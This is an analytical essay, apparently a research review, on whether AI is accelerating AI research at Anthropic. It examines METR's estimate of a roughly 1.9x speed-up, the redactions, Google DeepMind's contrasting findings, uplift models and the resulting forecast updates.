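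The assumption matters this much because recent models have nearly saturated the benchmarks. The S-shaped curve implies that most of a benchmark's tasks are of middling difficulty and few are extremely hard. If a benchmark has more extremely hard tasks than that, a model has to improve further to gain the last few percentage points, so the curve underestimates recent models' capabilities. If it has fewer, the curve overestimates them. The choice of curve makes less difference for older models, which scored in the middle of the range. The recent slope, which would show any acceleration, is therefore less certain than the earlier one. If the recent slope is 1.1 times the earlier one, the past year brought about 13 months of progress at the old rate, and if it is 2.9 times, almost three years.

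### Which models belong in the trend

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would make its growth since then look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the other developers' scores exaggerate what their models can do and the trend for Anthropic alone is the better guide. The public data do not show which explanation is right.

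METR also says that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the acceleration is a return to its normal pace. The lower figure of 1.4 fits this explanation, because other developers' models would make up for Anthropic's slow period.

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored far above the company's earlier trend. This could reflect one large advance or a lasting increase in Anthropic's rate of improvement. If Anthropic gained 6 extra points once and otherwise kept its old rate of 15 points a year, its models would gain 21 points in the first year and 15 in the second. If its rate rose permanently to 29 points a year, they would gain 29 in both. These explanations are hard to tell apart until there are enough models after Mythos Preview.

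According to Mowshowitz, a single jump at Mythos Preview could explain the public models but not the unreleased ones, which continue to improve faster than the old trend. Adding the latest of these raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

The data could reflect both a one-time jump and lasting faster growth. dprkay had Claude refit METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, fits the scores quite well. Starting the faster growth ten weeks later, to give staff time to use the new model, raises the figure to 1.69. A recent trend that leaves out the Mythos models is steeper than METR's, at 34.8 points a year, but dprkay suspects this is because the smaller models were catching up by learning from Mythos's output. These are a reader's quick refits of a published graph, but they show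 that Anthropic's lasting acceleration could be well below 1.9 even if every score is accurate.

AECI may also reveal less about research than its name suggests. Chan and colleagues warn that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far AI has automated real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths predicted from models' ECI scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the predicted tasks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents manage in practice and 41 times as long as those Google's agents manage.

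Scores could still show the right rate of progress if that gap stayed constant, but Naam finds that it is widening. The length of the tasks OpenAI's agents could handle grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trends implied. Researchers may have become more ambitious and given the agents messier work, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the widening gap is a good reason to doubt that the usefulness of Anthropic's models is growing twice as fast as before, even if their scores are.

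### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It could check this because it had Anthropic's figures for the compute used in each kind of training. More compute improves models, but it speeds up the pace of improvement only if compute starts to grow faster. A lab that triples its training compute every year gets roughly the same number of index points from the increase each year.

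By the same reasoning, hiring would explain an acceleration only if the staff grew faster than before or the new people were unusually good. Among the 11 researchers whom METR quotes, dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring, one as the biggest cause of the speedup and the other as one of the two biggest. A third favoured a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it. A fourth said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI.

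METR's own guess is that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain. A share of the acceleration converts into AI-driven acceleration as follows:

AI-driven acceleration = 1 + share × (total acceleration − 1)

| Total acceleration | If AI causes 80% of it | If AI causes 50% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.24x | 1.15x |
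| 2x | 1.8x | 1.5x |
| 3x | 2.6x | 2x |

Using METR's central figures, AI would be making Anthropic's models improve 1.8 times as fast as they would without it. The range is wide even if the 80 percent figure is correct.

The 80 percent applies to October 2026. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, which makes sense given the tools of the time. dprkay guesses that pre-training improvements take three to six months to show up in scores, so those that showed up in late 2025 would have been made around that summer, when Anthropic's staff had far weaker models than in 2026.

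If both of METR's judgements are right, the cause of the acceleration changed within a year. For the pace to have stayed constant through that year, as a single trend line assumes, the other factors would have had to fade about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That may have happened, if the gains from a new method ran out just as better agents arrived. The pace may also have changed. dprkay favors the explanation that Anthropic improved its models about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old rate, but there are too few models to test this.

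In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80 percent figure. If AI makes researchers faster, they can use more chips for experiments, so the company has a strong reason to provide more chips. Counting those extra chips separately brings AI's share below half. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's rule of thumb, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute.

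If AI triples a lab's labour and the lab also triples its research compute, research goes three times as fast. The extra labour alone would make research 1.83 times as fast, which accounts for 42 percent of the total gain. But if the compute were added first, it would make research 1.64 times as fast, and the labour would then account for the remaining 68 percent of the gain. There is no single correct split, because each input makes the other more valuable. Someone could even credit AI with the whole gain by arguing that the lab would not have bought the extra compute without it.

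METR's finding about training compute does not rule out compute as an explanation, because experiments can use a separate pool of chips. How much Tadepalli's objection lowers the 80 percent depends on how many chips Anthropic moved to research and why.

So far, AI mainly helps people rather than replacing them. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. However, researchers described "signs of life", meaning early results that suggest such contributions could come soon.

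### The redacted evidence

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's text, and METR could state whether its conclusions depended on something Anthropic had removed. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions cover key intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not discuss, though some items were hard to describe without revealing them.

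Readers can check the part of the argument that rests on AECI, at least roughly, by looking at the plotted scores and the range of estimates and refitting the trends, as dprkay did. But they can't verify the scores of unreleased models or follow METR's reasoning from the evidence to the 80 percent figure. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Forecasts of AI progress depend on whether that is right, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

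METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Publishing everything might not have produced agreement. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. But outsiders could then have debated those interpretations, including the cause that one researcher thought more likely than AI.

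Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to state exactly. He accepted that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them, saying the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their own research. That concern is reasonable, especially for people who worry about the pace of AI. It also suggests that some of the redacted material covers methods that competitors could copy, and a new method can speed up progress whether or not AI helped find it.

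METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Claude, mostly for data analysis. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also says it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Partway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

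None of this suggests that METR wanted to find a large acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected one, and Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Their conclusion is more credible because they changed their minds after seeing the evidence. Mowshowitz still thinks Congress should see the full report, and he supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it.

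### Anthropic's own statements

Anthropic's public position changed over the same year. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, the company had to explain why the model scored so far above its AECI trend. The trend line through earlier models, up to Opus 4.6, rose by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Anthropic argued that AI had not caused this jump. The people responsible for the advances had said in interviews with the company that the weaker models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic called these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

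Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, was weak evidence for Anthropic's account. It was only about one point above the old trend line, and a single strong model followed by an ordinary one looks more like a one-time advance than a lasting acceleration. But Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's strongest model, so it revealed little about how fast the company's best work was improving. The unreleased models that METR saw later were better evidence, and they suggested a lasting acceleration.

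In July, Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models. According to Cotra's summary, the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Automation of research, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, must also plausibly be the cause.

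Anthropic's risk report the following month, which covers February to July 2026, came close to that threshold. It describes internal research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic still called the risk from automated research low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less confident of this than before, because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

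The private version that Anthropic gave METR was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in this version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

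A difference of 0.03 means nothing when reasonable choices of method give results from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's public wording was accurate but gave readers the impression that the company was clearly on one side of the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but argues that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

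The report did discuss acceleration. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) had objected that the company's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before fully automating it.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already met it. If METR's central estimates are right, progress is about twice as fast and AI is a plausible cause, so Cotra's conclusion follows.

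However, METR compared recent progress with Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slow, whereas the policy's baseline is the fastest pace that Anthropic had sustained. If that was 18 points a year instead of 15, the recent rate of 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast. A company could therefore defend either answer. This is a weakness in the threshold, which is meant to show Anthropic and everyone else when the risk has changed but depends on an increase that is hard to measure.

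### Google DeepMind finds no significant acceleration

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the risk from AI speeding up its own development. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google's internal capability index had risen steadily, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google credited to more compute and organisational investment. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute to the work.

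The steady index is the relevant evidence here. The 88 percent measures how much AI does alone, not how much faster people work with it. Suppose an engineer could make a change by hand in four hours, or spend 20 minutes instructing and correcting an agent that makes it. With the agent, the engineer is 12 times as fast, but the change still counts towards the 88 percent. Similarly, OpenAI's researchers were using its agents heavily in October 2026, even though the agents needed help with most tasks of four to eight hours.

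Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview that the *Financial Times* published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Google had released four of the models between October 13 and November 18. Kavukcuoglu did not say that the process ran without people. *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next versions of Gemini.

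Some of the conflict comes from the meaning of "recursive self-improvement", which Faisal uses for any help that AI gives researchers with designing models, tuning settings, generating training data and fixing bugs. Google's finding concerns research from end to end, and AI could do a lot of these tasks without making the whole process much faster. The number of releases is also weak evidence of the pace of progress. The four models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a company can release several such versions of one generation without improving its best model any faster.

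The explanations for Argon are harder to reconcile. Google's safety report attributes Argon's strong score to compute and investment, while Kavukcuoglu attributes the quality of a series that includes Argon largely to AI's help. Both could be partly true, since agents that manage compute make additional compute more productive. But each leaves out the cause that the other emphasises, so someone who read only one would misunderstand what Google believes.

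### Why Google and Anthropic might differ

The two labs may really be progressing at different rates. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on stalled models, missed deadlines and burnout at Google DeepMind, and an engineer there spoke of "a big internal debacle". Such problems could cancel out gains from AI. They also make Google's explanation for Argon more believable, because the same engineer said that Google tends to respond to a failing project by reorganising it and moving compute. METR's estimate for all developers together is lower, which is further weak evidence that Anthropic is accelerating more than its competitors.

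Google may also be at an earlier stage than Anthropic. In April, Anthropic had one model well above its trend and said that people, not AI, were responsible. In October, Google had one model above its trend and gave a similar explanation. Anthropic's acceleration became clear only when later models stayed above the old trend. If Google's next models also stay above its old trend, its current steady index will have been the last one before its progress sped up.

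Differences in measurement could explain much of the rest. Google and Anthropic use different indexes, and METR's alternative analyses of Anthropic's data give an acceleration as low as 1.1 times, which could easily be mistaken for a steady rate. Google's finding also depends on what it counts as significant, so the finding might be compatible with an acceleration of 1.2 times.

Google and Anthropic both have reasons to slant what they say. A safety report that found a large acceleration could increase pressure on Google to restrict its models, while an interview with a financial newspaper is a chance to impress investors and customers. Anthropic has commercial reasons to present its models as powerful, but its public risk report used the more cautious of two defensible descriptions. A company can get into legal trouble for leaving a risk out of a stock-market filing, which may explain why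 Anthropic mentioned the threshold in its filing. These incentives don't show that either company misreported its data, but they are a reason to trust the slopes of the indexes more than executives' explanations for them.

The best way to separate these possibilities would be for the same outside evaluators to score both labs' unreleased models on one index, with the same baseline period. Any remaining difference would come from the labs themselves.

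## Whether the separate estimates fit together

In October 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift from AI at about 12x, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because AI progress speeds up by much less than researchers do. A simple growth model gives a rough idea of how much less, and of which estimates are hard to reconcile.

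### How much uplift a doubled pace requires

Cotra worked backwards from METR's finding the day after METR published it, asking how productive researchers would have to be if AI alone had doubled the pace of capability gains. Capabilities depend on effective compute, which grows through training compute and through better algorithms. Let a be the share of normal growth that comes from algorithms, and P the speed of algorithmic progress as a multiple of its normal speed. If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, then:

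overall pace = a × P + (1 − a)

If algorithms provide two thirds of normal growth and the rest continues at its normal rate, algorithmic progress must be 2.5 times as fast as normal to double the overall pace (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2). If algorithms provide half, it must be 3 times as fast.

Algorithmic progress in turn needs both labour and experiment compute. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, and that AI does not give the lab any extra chips for experiments. With a labour uplift of L:

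P = √L, so L = P²

Algorithmic progress at 2.5 times its normal speed therefore requires a labour uplift of 6.25x, and progress at 3 times requires 9x. Cotra widens the range for P to between 2 and 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain, and gets an uplift of 4x to 9x.

That much uplift would start the faster pace but not sustain it, because a lab that makes discoveries faster runs out of easy ones sooner. Normally, more staff and chips make up for the rising difficulty. Suppose a lab's efficiency normally triples each year, and each tripling makes further progress twice as hard. In three months at 2.5 times the normal speed, the lab gets through 0.625 of a tripling instead of 0.25. The extra 0.375 makes further progress 2^0.375, or about 1.3, times as hard, and labour alone has to make up for it. The required uplift rises by a factor of 1.3², from 6.25x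 to about 10.5x. Cotra's own guess for the present is about 10x, though it could be substantially more or less.

After a full year at double speed, the same example would require an uplift of about 50x, far above anything Anthropic's staff have reported. Either ideas get harder to find more slowly than in the example or, as dprkay suspects, Anthropic has been progressing at that speed for only part of the year.

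The agreement between 10x and the staff's 12x, which Cotra finds surprisingly close, is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra means serial uplift, whereas the staff voted on how much faster they did their own work, which can include much they would never have done by hand. The two numbers are also not fully independent. According to Lorica, METR reviewed employee surveys for its assessment, so the staff's impressions may have influenced METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

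### What each estimate of uplift would imply

Under the same equations, an uplift of 4x doubles the speed of algorithmic progress. Overall progress is then 1.5 times as fast if algorithms provide half of normal growth, and 1.67 times as fast if they provide two thirds.

| Estimate | Uplift | Algorithmic progress | Overall pace, algorithms half of growth | Overall pace, algorithms two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
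| METR's follow-up trial, returning developers | 1.2x | 1.10x | 1.05x | 1.06x |
| Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic, spring 2026 | 1.55x | 1.24x | 1.12x | 1.16x |
| Kwa, from Anthropic's code volume | 2.5x | 1.58x | 1.29x | 1.39x |
| Anthropic's survey, March 2026 | 4x | 2.00x | 1.50x | 1.67x |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | 12x | 3.46x | 2.23x | 2.64x |

The figure to compare with the last two columns is the AI-driven part of Anthropic's acceleration. At 1.9 times the old pace, progress is 0.9 above normal. METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of that, so:

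AI-driven pace = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Under the equations, this pace requires an uplift of 4.3x to 6x. That is slightly more than staff reported in March and much less than they reported in October. The March figure fits the timing better because research takes months to affect a model's scores. The 4.5x uplift for Fable 5, which combines METR's comparison of two Claude models with the staff's February estimate, would produce a similar pace, making overall progress 1.56 to 1.75 times as fast.

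If the 12x is a true serial uplift, it should soon raise the growth of Anthropic's capability index from the old 15 points a year to between 33 and 40, without allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. If the index is still rising at its recent 29 points a year in mid-2027, the staff were probably overestimating the uplift, or something other than labour is holding research back.

The trial result in the table looks far too low to explain Anthropic's pace, but it comes from open-source developers using the tools of late 2025. Low uplift outside the labs also helps explain why public contests and open-source projects showed no clear acceleration in algorithms. The technical workers in METR's survey thought AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. By the square-root rule, that would make algorithmic progress 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, a speedup too small to detect in the noisy records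 of those contests and projects.

The steady trend in Google's capability index is also compatible with considerable uplift. AI would have to make researchers 1.7 to 2 times as productive to make overall progress 1.2 times as fast, so Google's staff could be getting almost twice as much done with little change in that trend.

People disagree about how much uplift is alarming partly because their thresholds are for doubling different things. Kwa expects the speed of research to double at an uplift of about 3.5x. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, uses the same exponents but includes the growth of training compute, and estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress as a whole would take an uplift of 5.3x. Greenblatt understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8x.

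### If experiment compute is the tighter limit

The square root comes from the assumption that labour and experiment compute matter equally, which nobody has established. More generally:

P = L^λ

A lower λ means that research depends more on compute and less on labour. Within Greenblatt's range of 0.3 to 0.7, and with algorithms at two thirds of normal growth, the uplift needed for an AI-driven pace of 1.72 changes a great deal:

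| λ | Uplift needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.8x |
| 0.5 | 4.3x |
| 0.3 | 11.5x |

An uplift of 2.8x is close to Kwa's estimate from code volume, and 11.5x is close to the Slack polls, so the measured pace can't be used to tell which is right. METR's uncertainty about the pace also leaves a wide range of possible uplifts. With λ at 0.5, its range of 1.3 to 3 for the total acceleration corresponds to an uplift of just under 2x to almost 12x. Some choice of assumptions was likely to make the separate estimates fit together, so their agreement is only modest support for them.

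The formula also assumes that more labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. People who expect compute to be a bottleneck think that labour and compute are complements, like a recipe's ingredients, so that extra labour soon stops helping. Suppose they matter equally but substitute poorly for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Then:

P = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5)

Under this assumption, an uplift of 4x makes algorithmic progress 1.6 times as fast, and 12x makes it 1.85 times as fast. Even unlimited labour could not make it more than twice as fast. If algorithms provide two thirds of normal growth, overall progress could never exceed 1.67 times its old pace, just below the 1.72 from METR's figures. If METR's central figures are right, either labour and compute are better substitutes than assumed here, or Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips.

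Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour and research compute substitute for each other. They gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of an economic model. One version suggests that labour and compute are substitutes, and the other that they are complements. Four companies over eleven years provide too little data to choose between the versions, and nearly all of the data come from before agents did much research work.

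Tadepalli supports the argument that extra chips explain part of the acceleration by quoting a researcher at Anthropic, who said they were now held back by ideas and compute but no longer by code. If Anthropic increased experiment compute in full proportion to its labour uplift, on top of its usual growth, an uplift of only 2.1x would produce the same 1.72, and extra chips would account for almost half of the acceleration. This possibility is the strongest reason to doubt that Anthropic's pace proves an uplift near 10x.

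Under Tadepalli's argument, with Greenblatt's exponents, AI gets 55 percent of the credit and the extra chips get 45 percent. This lowers AI's share of the total acceleration from 80 percent to 44 percent, and the AI-driven pace from 1.72 to 1.4. The split assumes that each additional chip costs the lab the same as the last, which Tadepalli concedes is probably false. If a lab has to take chips from training or paying customers, it will add fewer, and AI's share will be larger.

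### How the estimate changed the forecasts

The AI Futures Project had predicted much slower acceleration. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* notes that the scenario depends on coding agents maturing into research agents that understand experiments better. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of the group's forecasting model.

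The forecasts are for the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo expected it soonest, with a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

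Several methods contributed to the change:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| full model, keeping only runs that match 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| recent growth in "research taste" continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated, extrapolated | late 2027 |
| staff's self-reported uplift, extrapolated | mid-2028 |

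The straight-line method assumes that automation will not speed up progress any further, so the 2027 date does not require an intelligence explosion. The date still depends on recent gains in test scores translating into better research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments, which is the ability tests measure least well.

The February date is the least reliable. The full model simulates many possible futures, and Lifland and colleagues kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November. Such runs were rare, and in most of them acceleration was also growing very quickly. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. They could not firmly establish why the original model had been wrong, so it is risky to rely on its most extreme runs.

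All of this also depends on METR's figures of 1.9 and 80 percent. Tadepalli's split gives an AI-driven pace of 1.4x. Applying the 80 percent to METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers together would give 1.3x. Either result would have surprised the group much less. The methods are also less independent than they look, because they all draw largely on data about one company, and Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as the biggest single influence on their forecasts. METR's results make it reasonable to expect automation sooner, but the evidence does not support much confidence in a particular year.

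### When a speed-up would sustain itself

AI can double the pace of progress without starting the self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues define. In their model, algorithms affect further progress in two ways. Better algorithms use up or open up ideas directly, and they also produce more capable models that help with research. Progress keeps accelerating without more staff or compute only if this condition holds:

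direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capabilities × effect of capabilities on research) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1 percent change in the step before it. If the direct effect is 0.4, the loop through more capable models has to contribute more than 0.6 for the total to exceed 1. In older industries such as farming and semiconductors, the direct effect is well below 1, which is why steady progress there has needed more and more researchers.

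Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for the acceleration to be self-sustaining, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. At 15 percent, productivity would double every five points. From engineers' reported uplift, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent a point since coding agents appeared, so productivity has doubled about every eight points. By this estimate the acceleration is not self-sustaining, though they think the gain per point has been growing.

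The later staff polls lead to a similar result. Reported uplift tripled between March and October 2026, from 4x to 12x. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's index would have risen by about 17 points over those months, so each point added about 7 percent to uplift. This calculation assumes that a point on Anthropic's index equals a point on Epoch's, and the October number comes from emoji votes. Still, even the highest estimate anyone at Anthropic has reported does not meet the condition. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, infer from METR's results that each point has recently been adding more than before, and they expect that to continue.

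The 15 percent is uncertain. In a July 2026 note on the paper, METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says the least certain part is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable. It lists several ways an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data or compute and models that get better at AI research but not at much else. METR doesn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

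One important way the speed-up could fizzle out is that AI runs out of the kind of discoveries it can make. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it makes the harvest much faster at first, then leaves people with the apples that take longest to pick. In METR's NanoGPT runs, agents quickly found one or two contributions' worth of improvement, then made little progress with the rest of their budget. A new model may be able to make harder discoveries, so whether the speed-up lasts depends on whether models improve faster than the easy gains run out.

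Progress could keep accelerating for years even if the loop never sustains itself, because labs keep adding compute. In Kwa's example, a lab's research compute grows eightfold over two years while its researchers' uplift reaches 3.5x. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then go about 5.1 times as fast, but AI's help with labour alone would only double the speed. A safety threshold based only on AI's contribution would therefore exclude most of the speedup.

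How explosive the growth could become depends on how long each cycle takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time, and shows that capabilities can't grow towards infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Even if it doesn't, they could still grow faster than exponentially. Anthropic's staff can't use a better model until the company has trained it, so training runs that take weeks or months limit how often the cycle can repeat, however fast the researchers become.

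### Why experts read the same evidence differently

The July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that experts often talked past each other because they had different models of automation in mind. In their January 2026 report on it, Toner and colleagues describe four:

| Model | What happens as AI does more of the research |
|---|---|
| explosion | productivity rises 10-fold, then 100-fold, and AI overcomes each bottleneck |
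| fizzle | automation keeps increasing, but each round of research yields too little to speed up the next |
| Amdahl's law | the tasks AI can't do limit the pace, and people stay closely involved |
| expanding pie | progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do |

Toner and colleagues adapted their diagrams of the last two from Sayash Kapoor, who had used them to contrast *AI 2027* with *AI as Normal Technology*, the essay he wrote with Arvind Narayanan. The expanding pie is the more interesting version of their case because it allows for very fast progress. When agents began writing code, Anthropic's engineers moved to directing agents and reviewing their work, which had been a small part of the job. If that keeps happening, the uplift measured on the old tasks will always be larger than the uplift across the whole job, because the old tasks make up a shrinking share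 of the work.

METR's finding of a doubled pace counts against the view that bottlenecks would prevent any noticeable acceleration by now. It is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's broader view, which concerns what happens later and how long AI takes to change the rest of the economy. All four models allow for an early period in which AI makes research about twice as fast, but they differ on what happens after that.

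New evidence may not settle the matter, because optimists and sceptics can both explain away results they did not expect. Toner and colleagues cite models that struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software that would soon improve. Optimists about automation also see a growing share of automated tasks as momentum, while sceptics reply that labs are automating the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so the growth is weak evidence about the rest. If Anthropic's staff point to a 12x uplift, sceptics can answer that it covers only such tasks.

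Toner and colleagues suggest evidence that would be harder to explain away. A lab could report how much of its experiment compute goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people. Chips are expensive, so managers are unlikely to give many of them to AI's ideas unless those ideas work. The lab could also record whether its researchers keep taking on new kinds of work. If they do and progress stays fast, that would support the expanding-pie view. If their role shrinks and progress keeps accelerating, that would seriously weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's case.
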